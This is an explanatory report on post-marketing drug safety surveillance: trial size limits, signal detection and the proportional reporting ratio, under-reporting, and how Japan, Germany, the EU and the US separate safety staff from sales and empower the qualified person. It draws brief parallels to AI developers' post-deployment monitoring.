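# Drug safety surveillance and its lessons for AI developers

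## How are medicines watched after they go on sale?

Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing evidence about a medicine's harms, mainly after it goes on sale, and acting on that evidence. Doctors and patients supply much of it. The company with legal permission to sell the medicine, called the marketing authorisation holder in EU law, is responsible for the medicine's safety and employs staff to gather and assess reports of harm. Regulators check that work and can require changes. The main regulators in this report are the European Medicines Agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the United Kingdom.

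An adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended response to a medicine. It counts as "suspected" until someone judges a causal link likely. Reaching that judgment can take a long time, because people who take medicines are often already ill, and some would have had the same stroke or rash without the medicine.

### What trials miss

Before a medicine is approved, companies run clinical trials, mostly to find out whether it works. These trials include far fewer people than will later take the medicine. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, looked at 498 new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted how many people had received each one before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. For the two groups combined, the yearly median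 fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017 on.

When no one in a drug's trials suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three estimates how common that effect could still be. If the true risk is p per person, the chance of seeing no case among n people is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. So if 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is still compatible with that result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A drug carrying that risk would cause 2,000 cases among two million users. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may be zero. The limit is about 1 in 600 for the median ordinary medicine in the European count and about 1 in 110 for the median orphan medicine.

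Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) note in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 150 of the 3,000 people were over 80, the trials cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 50 at that age, and an average across all patients can hide it. They also show that the ceiling may be far above the normal rate. If 6,000 patients are each followed for six months and none develops liver failure, the trials cover 3,000 patient-years and the ceiling is 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the trials have ruled out only rates more than a hundred times the normal one.

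Harm from a drug is also hard to detect when the harm is a common illness. If a drug raises the risk of heart attack by a third, the extra cases add to a number that is already large, and a modest-sized trial can easily miss the increase. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) therefore mentions larger trials for drugs that might add to an already significant rate of illness or death.

Some harms take time to develop. For drugs meant for long-term use, the FDA generally recommends that 1,500 people take the product before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of those 100 people has a harm that appears only after a year, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. The international guideline that European regulators use sets slightly lower numbers, with 1,000 people in total and 300 of them for six months. Bouwman and colleagues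 could confirm that 83 of 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use met that six-month standard. Much of the shortfall may be poor record-keeping, since the public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for 57 of the 154.

The FDA accepts that no trial programme could be large enough to detect every safety problem, and it expects some risks to emerge only once tens of thousands or millions of people use a medicine.

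### Thalidomide and the first reporting schemes

Britain had no formal system for noticing such risks until the 1960s, when it set one up because of thalidomide. The official *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (The Stationery Office, 2004) gives the chronology. The drug went on sale in West Germany in 1956 as a sedative and reached Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it strongly for morning sickness in early pregnancy. In 1959 the first reports appeared in Germany of babies with phocomelia, a malformation in which limbs are short or missing, but the manufacturer firmly rejected any link. Thalidomide stayed on the German market until 27 November 1961 and on the British market until 2 December. The review puts the toll at about 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them British. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that 12,000 infants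 were affected, of whom 40 per cent died. The United States avoided the same harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, thought the safety data insufficient and withheld approval.

Individual doctors connected thalidomide to birth defects. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally present in about 1.5 per cent of babies, affected up to 20 per cent of those whose mothers had taken the drug (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). A Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany.

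The schemes of the 1960s were designed to collect suspicions like these routinely. On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chairman of Britain's new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for a prompt report whenever a patient developed an "untoward condition" that a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove the link, and the health ministers promised never to use the reports for discipline or for enquiries about prescribing costs. The reply-paid forms were yellow, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name, and within a year up to 100 were arriving each week. In 1968 ten countries began to pool their reports through a World Health Organization programme, which had 165 member countries by 2019, according to *WHODrug*.

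### From one report to a decision

Suppose that a family doctor in Lisbon sees a 58-year-old woman who has developed jaundice five weeks after starting a new drug for joint pain. If the doctor reports the case without being asked, pharmacovigilance staff call it a spontaneous report. Several steps must follow before a new warning appears in the packet, and nearly all of them require someone's judgment. Launch pressure, which is commercial pressure to release a product or keep selling it unchanged despite unresolved safety evidence, can influence those judgments.

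The doctor first decides whether to report at all, and whether to tell the national regulator or the company. A usable report needs only an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If it goes to the company, an employee must recognise it as a safety report and pass it to the safety staff, which does not always happen. EU law makes one named individual, the qualified person, responsible for the system in which those staff work. The staff must determine whether the report has to go on to the authorities. The current international standard took effect in the EU in March 2026 as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). It leaves that question to regional and local rules, which may depend on how serious the reaction is or whether it was expected, as RAPS's *ICH adopts E2D(R1) guideline on post-approval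 safety* explains.

Next, a coder translates the doctor's words into a term from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary for such reports. The Lisbon case could become "jaundice", "hepatitis" or "drug-induced liver injury". The choice can matter a good deal. If eight similar cases are split evenly among four terms, each term has only two cases, too few to trigger the usual statistical alarm. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) allows analysts to treat terms as synonyms if a doctor with a single patient and no specialist's opinion could not necessarily decide between them.

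A safety physician then judges seriousness and causality. A reaction is serious if it kills, threatens life, puts or keeps someone in hospital, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. A violent headache may be severe without being serious in this sense. To judge causality, the physician asks whether the timing fits, whether the jaundice faded when the woman stopped the drug, whether it came back if she took it again, and whether anything else could explain it. There is nearly always another possible explanation, such as gallstones, alcohol or another medicine. A company cannot discard a report because it doubts the link, since a spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even when the reporter gives no view on cause. But the physician's opinion affects whether colleagues later treat the case as strong or weak evidence.

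A single report of jaundice rarely shows whether a medicine caused it, so the report goes into a database such as EudraVigilance, the EU's central collection of suspected reactions. Staff search the database for signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed risk strongly enough to justify investigation but does not yet prove harm. They can read cases individually or, when there are too many, screen them statistically. They have some discretion over how often to search and which patterns to pursue. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) allows them to use scientific judgement both to leave some statistical alerts alone and to follow up combinations of medicine and reaction that raised no alert.

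Companies have recently gained some latitude at this stage. Savvaidou (2025) explains the change on behalf of the agency in *Impact of the EudraVigilance Signal Detection Pilot termination by MAHs*. The EU has ended a pilot scheme that required companies to send regulators a separate notice of each validated signal from EudraVigilance for a limited list of substances. All companies must still monitor the database and use it alongside their other sources, but each decides at which step to bring it in.

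Validation follows detection and checks whether the documents contain enough evidence to justify more work. The European Medicines Agency lists what to consider: whether the product information already mentions the reaction, how many cases remain after duplicates are removed, how many of those are convincing, whether the illness began after a similar interval each time, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. The list has no scoring system and no minimum, and could hardly have one, because medicines and diseases differ so much. A team reluctant to find a problem can therefore call a cluster of cases poorly documented and drop the matter for the time being. As a safeguard, the agency requires companies to record each decision, its date and its reasons, so that an inspector can read them later.

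Assessment brings in all the other evidence, including trial results, published studies and health records. In the EU, the hardest questions go to the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. One of its members, or a lead country, has 30 days to decide whether the committee should take up a validated signal. If the committee wants more data, the company normally has two months to supply them and the committee has two more to assess them. There may be several rounds. The committee usually asks the company to review all the relevant data and include its own discussion and conclusion. This means the company writes one of the main documents in the case, even though it has the most to lose, and it may also comment on the draft verdict. Regulators can check the company's account of the cases because they have full access to every report in EudraVigilance, but this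 won't reveal a study that the company has failed to mention.

A faster process applies to an "emerging safety issue", a problem that may call for prompt action and warnings to patients. The company must notify regulators within three working days of establishing that a problem meets this definition. Time spent deliberating before that point does not count towards the limit.

In the last step, the committee can recommend a change to the product information, a letter to doctors, a new study, an inspection, a wider legal review, or nothing beyond routine monitoring. In Britain, Yellow Card reports have contributed to outcomes ranging from new warnings to withdrawal, according to The Stationery Office. Alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, got new warnings and dosing instructions in 1996 after severe injuries to the gullet. The antipsychotic sertindole left the market in 1998 because of sudden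 cardiac deaths and returned in 2002 with stronger warnings. Regulators suspended cisapride, a stomach drug, in 2000 because of serious heart reactions. The choice of measure depends on the benefit-risk balance, which is a judgement of whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms for its approved use. A company can argue in good faith for a mild warning when a regulator prefers a restriction, and it continues to sell the drug under the old label while they argue.

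### The proportional reporting ratio

Statistical screening looks for disproportionality, a sign that people report an event more often with one medicine than with others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, for which *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives the formula:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that name both the drug and the event, and b is the number that name the drug with some other event. For all other drugs, c is the number of reports that name the event, and d is the number of remaining reports. With invented figures for the joint-pain drug, the table looks like this.

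| | Reports of liver injury | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-pain drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Liver injury appears in 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, a proportion of 0.02. For other drugs, it appears in 200 of 100,000 reports, a proportion of 0.002. The ratio is 0.02/0.002 = 10.

Analysts use thresholds to decide which high ratios to follow up. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies the established ones: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how poorly chance explains the pattern) of at least 4. The invented drug meets all three easily. Its ratio is 10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.3 to 15.8, and its chi-squared value is about 148. If it had only 100 reports, two of them of liver injury, the ratio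 would still be 10, but the drug would not meet the three-case minimum.

Setting the thresholds requires judgment. Very low thresholds produce so many false alarms that staff have less time for the true ones, while thresholds that are too high cause real reactions to be detected late or missed. The European Medicines Agency cites studies in which the choice of thresholds affected performance more than the choice of statistic. It advises organisations to set their criteria in advance where they can, and to test them on the database they will use.

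### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The ratio of 10 and the 2 per cent both compare reports with other reports, so they do not mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times more likely or that one user in 50 suffers it. Databases of spontaneous reports do not record how many people took each drug, a limitation that *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* notes in the FDA's database. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 users if 10,000 people took the joint-pain drug and 1 in 500,000 if ten million did, but the ratio would be 10 in both cases.

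The 20 reports are also an unknown fraction of the real cases. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises figures from a review by Hazell and Shakir, the source of the usual estimate of under-reporting. The review gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers could detect with those that anyone had reported. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. At those rates, 20 reports might represent about 110, 330 or 1,000 cases, so nobody can simply scale the reports up.

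Doctors do not reliably report even the most serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4 per cent were reported to the national monitoring programme. The British review of 2004 found that mandatory reporting had not raised reporting rates in the countries that had it. The review also recommended accepting reports from patients, which the Yellow Card Scheme had not done until then. Patients leave reactions unreported too, and *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on why.

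Reporting also rises and falls for reasons unconnected with harm. The Stationery Office notes increases in Britain in the mid-1970s, after the heart drug practolol was withdrawn, and in 1986, when Yellow Cards first appeared in doctors' prescription pads. Publicity can move the ratio in either direction even when the number of liver injuries stays the same. Suppose a newspaper story about the joint-pain drug leads doctors to report 30 liver injuries they would otherwise have left unreported. Liver injury now features in 50 of 1,030 reports, and the ratio rises from 10 to 24. If the story is instead about nausea and prompts 1,000 reports of it, liver injury features in 20 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio falls from 10 to 5.

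For these reasons, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against using such ratios to infer causes or calculate incidence, which can cause unjustified alarm. Still, the European Medicines Agency reports that disproportionality methods have detected many reactions earlier than other methods, and that the ratios correlate with the relative risks epidemiologists later measure. A high ratio is a good reason to review the case files and, if doubt remains, to fund a study that counts how many people use the medicine.

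### Why compare medicines with AI models?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and assessing evidence about a model's behaviour and effects after release. Like drug companies, these developers test a product on limited numbers of people and tasks, then release it to a far larger and more varied public, where rare, delayed or unevenly spread harms may appear for the first time. The developer then holds much of the evidence while also earning its revenue from the product. Medicine has about sixty years of experience with this arrangement, including laws about who inside a company may judge the evidence and many cases in which it was misjudged. How far that experience applies to AI is debatable, because a developer can change a model at any time, whereas a tablet stays the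 same from year to year.

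## What does the law keep drug safety staff separate from?

Where drug law separates safety staff from another part of the company, it separates them from sales. Japan requires a safety department that is independent of sales, and Germany requires one independent officer. EU law makes each company appoint a qualified person with enough authority to do the job, but does not say which departments that person must stay out of. US law sets reporting duties and deadlines and lets companies organise the work as they like. None of these laws says that safety staff must be separate from research and development, although one clause in Japan's might be broad enough to require it.

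### Japan

Japan's health ministry set out its rule in the *Ministerial Ordinance on Standards for Post-Marketing Safety Management* (2004), usually known as the Good Vigilance Practice ordinance. It took effect on 1 April 2005 as part of a wider reform of drug licensing, which had been built around manufacturers and importers. The reform added a licence for the company that puts a product on the market. *Enforcement of the Ordinance on Standards for Quality Control* (2004), a ministry notice on a companion ordinance, explains that the aim was to make clearer who is responsible for products on sale. Compliance with the safety ordinance is a condition of the new licence, so the authorities can refuse one to a company that runs drug safety from its sales office.

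Article 4 applies to companies that sell prescription medicines, high-risk medical devices or regenerative products such as cell therapies. Each must have a safety department with enough capable staff. The department must be independent of sales and of any other department likely to hinder its work. Its head, the safety manager, may not belong to a sales department and needs three years' experience in safety or similar work. Experience only as a medical representative, the employee who visits doctors on the company's behalf, does not meet this requirement.

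Under the ordinance, companies that sell only non-prescription medicines do not need a central department, and their safety manager does not need three years' experience. The manager must still be independent of sales. The same rules apply to cosmetics makers.

The ministry gave its reasons in a later notice, *Enforcement of the Ordinance on Post-Marketing Safety Management Standards* (2014). It wanted safety managers to review evidence and plan measures on purely scientific grounds, with as little influence as possible from business considerations such as profitability. Its examples of other departments likely to hinder safety work were those that handle shares and bonds and those that handle mergers. Tokyo's public health institute repeats these examples in its training slides, *GVP for Drug Marketing Businesses, Practice 1* (2019). The ministry does not explain why it chose them, but a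 new warning can lower a share price or upset a merger, so staff in these departments may want to delay it even though they do not sell drugs.

Sales staff may still collect safety information. The Tokyo institute's *GVP for Drug Marketing Businesses, Overview 2* mentions sales departments and customer enquiry desks as able to do this work, provided the safety department instructs, checks and trains the people involved. This is practical because a sales representative who visits a clinic may be the first person in the company to hear about a reaction. The ministry also lets others do preparatory statistical analysis, but the safety manager must assess what the information means and draft the response.

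The safety manager can propose anything from a revised package insert to a recall or a halt in sales, but a more senior person normally decides. *Implementation and Challenges of PV-QMS in Japan* (Asano, 2025), a talk on quality systems for drug safety, translates this person's title as "pharmaceutical officer". The officer must respect the safety manager's opinions, and the manager must put them in writing when necessary and keep a copy. The company must in turn respect the officer's opinions. Respecting an opinion does not require following it, so a company can overrule a safety manager, though this leaves a written record of the disagreement that an inspector can find. Article 4 bars the safety manager from belonging to sales, but not the officer who makes the decision.

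Japan is now strengthening these posts. According to Osaka Prefecture's *The 2025 Revision of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act* (2026), a law of 21 May 2025 adds the requirement for a medicines safety manager to the Act itself; previously, only the ordinance required one. The law also allows the health minister to order a company to replace its safety manager or a responsible director. In recent enforcement cases, directors had taken part in violations. These changes must take effect within two years of the law's publication. The power to order a replacement could help when a safety manager is too close to the business, but it does not protect a manager whom the company wants to remove for being too strict.

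### Germany

German law gives independence to an individual officer. Any company that puts finished medicines on the German market must appoint this officer, called a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, or graduated plan officer. The title refers to the official plan German authorities use to match their response to the seriousness of a drug risk. The officer must report drug risks, including quality defects and counterfeits, to the authorities without delay, even if they are only suspected.

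Section 19(6) of the AMWHV, the regulation on the manufacture of medicines, requires this officer to be independent of sales and distribution units. A leaflet from the health authority of the state of Hesse, *Merkblatt Stufenplanbeauftragte/r gemäß § 63a AMG* (Hessisches Landesamt für Gesundheit und Pflege), explains how the authority checks this. The company must sign a declaration and supply proof, such as an organisation chart. The officer must declare in writing that he or she can do the job and has sufficient powers. The authority also wants a direct telephone number, not a switchboard, that reaches the officer at any hour.

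Companies must tell the authorities before they change officers, or immediately afterwards if the change was unforeseen. Failing to do so is an administrative offence, and so is acting as the officer without having been notified to the authority. A company therefore can't easily replace an awkward officer without the authority knowing. The proof of the officer's independence is weaker. A chart shows who reports to whom but not who sets the officer's bonus, and the declaration of sufficient powers comes from someone the company pays.

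The German rule is also narrower than the Japanese one. It covers the officer, whereas Article 4 covers the whole department that assesses the evidence. And it has no general clause about other departments that might hinder the work, so a German officer could report to the head of mergers without violating the wording of section 19(6).

German lawmakers left less explanation than the Japanese ministry did. When the regulation went through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, two committees disagreed about the officer's role. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2006) records that the economic committee wanted to delete a sentence in section 19(4) that brought the officer into certain cases. It argued that companies already dealt with the matter through their quality systems and that EU law did not require the sentence. The health committee objected that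 the sentence ensured that the marketing authorisation holder would be informed. Neither committee commented on the officer's independence from sales, and the document gives no reason for it, perhaps because the committees thought the reason was obvious.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU's main law on medicines, *Directive 2001/83/EC* of the European Parliament and Council (2001), instead requires every marketing authorisation holder to have a qualified person permanently at its disposal, who must live and work in the EU (Article 104). An implementing regulation of 2012 adds that this person must have enough authority to influence the company's safety work and the quality system behind it. Neither text requires the person to be independent of sales or any other department.

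The directive does require independence for national authorities, which under Article 105 must keep permanent control of the money for their own drug safety work, even when companies pay fees for it. So EU lawmakers had independence in mind when they rewrote these articles in 2010, but they chose other safeguards for companies. A company must assess all safety information scientifically, audit its system regularly, and put the main audit findings in a file that it makes available on request. It can remove a finding only once it has fixed the problem.

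Japan's rules are weaker on this point. Its ordinance requires a regular self-inspection, and the ministry allows the safety manager to carry it out, so a safety department that is independent of sales may still inspect its own work. Asano finds that the EU guideline covers audits, compliance monitoring and reviews by senior management, none of which the Japanese ordinance requires. Many Japanese companies have added such measures anyway, often because they sell in Europe or have European partners. In surveys of members of the Japan Society of Quality Assurance, the share with at least part of an EU-style quality system rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2023.

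In the United States, the law places these duties on the company as a whole. Section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the holder of a drug approval to report each serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning about it. The company must also send periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that, and have written procedures for receiving and evaluating cases. The regulation doesn't require an equivalent of the EU's qualified person. An American company can put its safety staff under the head of sales if it meets the deadlines. If it also sells in Germany or Japan, it must follow the rules there too.

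| | Whom must the company appoint? | Which departments must they be independent of? | Does the rule name research and development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A safety manager, who for prescription medicines heads a central safety department | Sales, and any other department likely to hinder safety work | No |
| Germany | A graduated plan officer | Sales and distribution | No |
| EU | A qualified person with sufficient authority | None named | No |
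| United States | No equivalent officer | None named | No |

### Research and development in the legal texts

Only Japan's clause on "any other department" could cover research and development. An inspector might argue that a development department hinders safety work if its scientists keep explaining away bad news about their own drug. But the ministry's examples all concern money, and its stated reason is to keep out considerations such as profitability, so neither would support that argument.

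In its 2014 notice, the ministry mentions the development department as a partner to the safety department. Japan approves some drugs on the condition that the company write a risk management plan, which sets out the drug's known and possible risks and how the company will study and reduce them. The ministry tells the safety department to work with the development department on this plan, because the company has to start weighing benefits and risks while the drug is still in development. The safety department can still be independent, since two departments can share data without reporting to the same manager. But the instruction to cooperate suggests that the ministry regarded developers mainly as a source of knowledge.

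The industry association Pharma Deutschland's *Stellenbeschreibung des Stufenplanbeauftragten* (2013), a model job description for the German officer at a fictional company, repeats the requirement of independence from sales and distribution. It also lists safety reporting from the company's own clinical trials among the officer's tasks. The association evidently saw no conflict between that independence and regular work with the people who run trials.

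### Where companies put their safety staff

These laws leave companies a wide choice about whom safety staff report to. It could be the head of research, the head of quality, or a chief medical officer who runs neither research nor sales. All three arrangements would satisfy the German rule. They would also satisfy the Japanese one if the pharmaceutical officer supervised the department and no inspector invoked the general clause.

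Asano describes the usual structure in Japan. The safety manager and the quality manager work side by side, and both report to the pharmaceutical officer, who answers to the head of the company. Safety concerns can therefore reach the head of the company without going through the sales director or the research director. The rules call for this structure, but a company can comply with them while the same executive controls the budgets of safety and development.

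Outsiders cannot easily tell how many large companies use each arrangement, because the most useful records go to the authorities. Hesse receives organisation charts, and EU regulators can ask for the file that describes a company's safety system. Job titles alone don't show which arrangement a company uses. A chief medical officer who reports to the chief executive can give safety staff a manager outside both research and sales, but one who reports to the head of research leaves them inside the development organisation. An outsider would also need to know who appoints the head of safety, who sets that person's pay, and who has the final word when safety staff and developers disagree.

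A correct organization chart doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Asano's list of recent scandals at Japanese drug companies includes adverse reactions reported late to regulators, falsified test data and products contaminated with other products. The independence rule had already been in force for years. These scandals don't prove the rule useless, because the list gives no causes and nobody knows how many reports would have been late without the rule. Understaffing and poor procedures can delay a report just as commercial pressure can, and separating safety staff from sales does little to fix either.

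### The case for separating safety from development

The main argument for separation is that developers have reasons to defend a drug. A team may have spent ten years on it. Its members chose the dose, designed the trials and told regulators that the benefits outweighed the harms. A new risk found after launch can make it look as if they missed something, and it may threaten their reputations and their next budget. Even an honest developer who believes that a drug is safe will tend to find explanations other than the drug more convincing in a doubtful case.

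Suppose that two people in the trials of the invented joint-pain drug from the previous section had abnormal liver tests, and the trial physician attributed both to alcohol. After launch, six reports of jaundice arrive, and two of those patients also drank. If the same physician assesses the new cases, alcohol is an easy explanation, and accepting the drug as the cause would mean reopening the earlier judgment. A newcomer would have no earlier judgment to protect, and might ask whether the two trial cases had the same cause as the six new ones.

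The Japanese ministry's reasoning offers some support for this argument. The ministry counted departments that handle shares and mergers as possible threats to safety work, which implies that a department can have an unsuitable interest in the outcome without selling anything. A development department whose funding depends on the drug's success has such an interest too. But this reasoning could apply too widely. If the company pays its staff partly in shares, everyone, including the safety manager, has a stake in the share price, and moving the safety department elsewhere in the company would not remove that stake.

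### The case against

The strongest reason to keep the two together is that developers know what the drug did in animals, why they rejected a higher dose and which patients they kept out of the trials. Trials are small, but they usually record doses, dates and laboratory results in more detail than doctors' spontaneous reports do. A safety physician who followed the joint-pain drug through its trials would remember the two abnormal liver tests when the first report of jaundice arrived, while one who joined at launch might never hear of them.

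Safety work also starts long before a drug goes on sale, because someone has to assess reactions during the trials and list the risks to watch after approval. If a different team takes over at launch, the handover can leave a gap in this work just when far more people start taking the drug. Small companies may also employ only one or two people who understand the drug well enough to do either team's job.

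Even a formally separate safety department depends on developers' goodwill if it has to ask them for every trial file, because they can slow it down by answering late or incompletely. It would need direct access to the data and enough specialists to interpret them. Otherwise it might still have to accept the developers' account.

### Separating the decision from the data

The disagreement is partly about what to separate. The arguments against separation are mostly about access to data and expertise, while the arguments for it are mostly about who makes the decision. Japan allows sales representatives to gather reports but requires the safety manager to judge them, which shows that a company can separate gathering information from making decisions. A company could treat developers similarly. They would have to hand over their data and could argue for their interpretation, but someone outside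 their department would decide whether a signal needed action and record any disagreement.

Developers supply judgments along with their data. By the time a trial file reaches the safety department, a physician has already decided whether the drug probably caused each reaction, and a coder has already chosen between "hepatitis" and "abnormal liver test". A sales representative who passes on a doctor's report has much less influence over its content. To get an independent view, the safety department would have to review the original records of at least the serious cases, which takes time and specialist staff.

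A company could instead have one safety team for both trials and marketed drugs, under a chief medical officer outside research and sales. This would avoid the handover at launch, and no safety physician would report to the head of the project. But a physician who judged the two trial cases harmless would have the same reason to defend that judgment in any department. A second assessor who had no part in the trials may reduce that bias more than a new reporting line would.

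The legal texts aren't enough to tell whether commercial influence or closeness to developers is the greater risk. Japan and Germany guard against commercial influence but let companies decide how close safety staff should be to developers. Cases where a company explained away a real harm are better evidence. If commercial managers overruled scientists who had recognised the danger, separation from sales addresses the main problem, and close ties to development may even help. If the scientists explained the danger away, separation from sales would not have fixed the problem.

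## What can the qualified person for drug safety do?

A safety officer who is independent of the sales department still needs some power over what the company does. In the EU, this officer is the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). The QPPV should be able to see all of the company's safety evidence and must have real influence over its safety work, but EU law does not give the QPPV a veto over sales or labels.

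### Origins of the post

The European Union (1993) created the post of qualified person on 14 June 1993 through Directive 93/39/EEC, for medicines that national authorities approve, and gave member states until the end of 1994 to comply. A regulation of 22 July 1993, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, created the same post for medicines with a single European approval. Some accounts date the post to 2004, the year of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), which replaced the July 1993 regulation. A reader who looks only at the newer text could easily think it created the post.

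In 1993 the qualified person's job was mainly to collect reports and deal with regulators. He or she ran a system that gathered, in one place in the Community, every suspected reaction reported to the company's staff and medical representatives. He or she also prepared the company's safety reports and made sure the company answered the authorities' questions fully and promptly, including questions about how much of a drug it had sold.

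*Directive 2001/83/EC* kept these duties and included another, to give the authorities any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks, such as information from safety studies. The rule that the person must live in the Community came later, in the 2004 regulation and an amendment to the directive.

The job grew in 2010, when European Union lawmakers rewrote the directive's chapter on drug safety. Under Article 104, the qualified person is now responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's whole pharmacovigilance system, and must work as well as live in the Union. The company gives the person's name and contact details to the national authority and the European Medicines Agency. According to the trade article *How to register a QPPV?*, the company must also register the person in EudraVigilance and, if the qualified person changes, nominate a successor within ten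 calendar days.

### Duties and the master file

The EU directive requires a company to have a qualified person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Under Module I of the EU's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices, in the English version from Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2013), this person is the single contact point for regulators at any hour and the contact for inspections. The company must also arrange a back-up whom regulators can reach through the same contact details. If only a database specialist can retrieve reports of reactions, the company should plan for that specialist's help at night too.

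The qualified person must be an individual, not a firm, but need not be a doctor. One without basic medical training must have documented help from a medically trained person. The qualified person's tasks include keeping an overview of the safety of every product, knowing what conditions regulators attached to each approval, and ensuring that the company submits correct and complete data. The qualified person may delegate work on a particular drug to an expert, and in a large company usually has to. A safety physician may therefore know the evidence about the joint-pain drug much better than the qualified person registered with the regulator.

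Much of the job concerns the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how the company monitors the safety of its medicines. The file identifies the qualified person and the back-up arrangements, sets out the company's organisation, and lists the sites where staff collect reports, enter them in the database, look for signals and manage safety studies. It also covers staffing, record-keeping, instructions for critical tasks, unresolved audit findings and any work contracted out, with the products and territories involved.

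An inspector could learn from the file which office handles the reports of jaundice and whether a recent audit criticised its work. The company's opinion on whether the drug caused the jaundice belongs in the case records and safety reports instead. The qualified person must be able to check that the file is accurate and should be told of any changes to it. The company keeps the file for at least five years after it shuts down the system, and safety data on each medicine for at least ten years after the medicine's authorisation ends.

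### Access, influence and veto

Suppose the qualified person at the company selling the joint-pain drug becomes convinced that it injures the liver, but the chief executive does not want a warning on the label. The qualified person would first need access to the evidence. Influence would help them change the chief executive's mind, and a veto would let them stop sales until the label changed.

Module I asks companies to make sure that the qualified person receives all relevant information and can get anything else he or she considers relevant. This includes emerging safety concerns, finished and unfinished clinical trials, and information from business partners. The qualified person should be able to get data from the reactions database at any time. If the company plans to buy another firm or its products, it should tell the qualified person as early as possible, because a purchase can bring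 in unfamiliar drugs and years of old reports.

Most of the provisions on the qualified person's access to information are guidance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012) explains that "shall" usually marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice on how to meet one, and the passages on access mostly use "should". A company that hid trial results from its qualified person would still find this hard to defend at an inspection, because it would have to show that someone without those results could do the job.

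Article 10 of the 2012 implementing regulation requires companies to give the qualified person "sufficient authority to influence" their safety work and its quality system. It also requires a written job description and a chart showing where the person stands in the hierarchy. The regulation doesn't define "sufficient", so Module I gives examples. The qualified person should be able to change the safety system, start an audit, and request changes to the safety terms of contracts when the company acquires products. He or she should also contribute when the company prepares urgent restrictions or messages to doctors and patients.

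The agency strengthened one of these powers after consulting on its draft, which listed "providing input into risk management plans" among the person's responsibilities. In the final version, the person should have sufficient authority over the content of those plans. This matters because the plan for the joint-pain drug might determine whether doctors have to test patients' livers. But elsewhere the final version still refers to giving input into the plans, so it is unclear whether the qualified person or a more senior manager makes the final decision about their content.

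Article 104, Article 10 and Module I do not give the qualified person a veto over the sale of a medicine. The closest power is a role in approving the plans for certain safety studies. Refusing to approve a plan could delay the study, and a safety officer who is worried about a medicine would seldom want that.

The qualified person's direct line to regulators may be more useful. Module I makes this person responsible for giving regulators any information relevant to the balance of benefits and risks, and for answering their questions fully and promptly. If the chief executive rejects the warning, the qualified person can still make sure that regulators have the jaundice cases and trial results that support it. Regulators can then demand the warning or suspend the drug. This takes time, and the drug stays on sale under its old label until they act.

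Pressing the point also takes some courage, because none of these three texts protects a qualified person from being dismissed for it. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of certain rules, but a company can reject the qualified person's reading of doubtful evidence without breaking any rule.

### The qualified person who certifies batches

EU law also uses the title "qualified person" for a very different job in drug manufacturing. This person must certify that each batch of a medicine was made and checked as the law and the product's authorisation require. Without the certificate, the company may not release the batch for sale. The law does give this person a veto, but a narrow one, because a batch can meet every specification and still contain a drug that damages livers.

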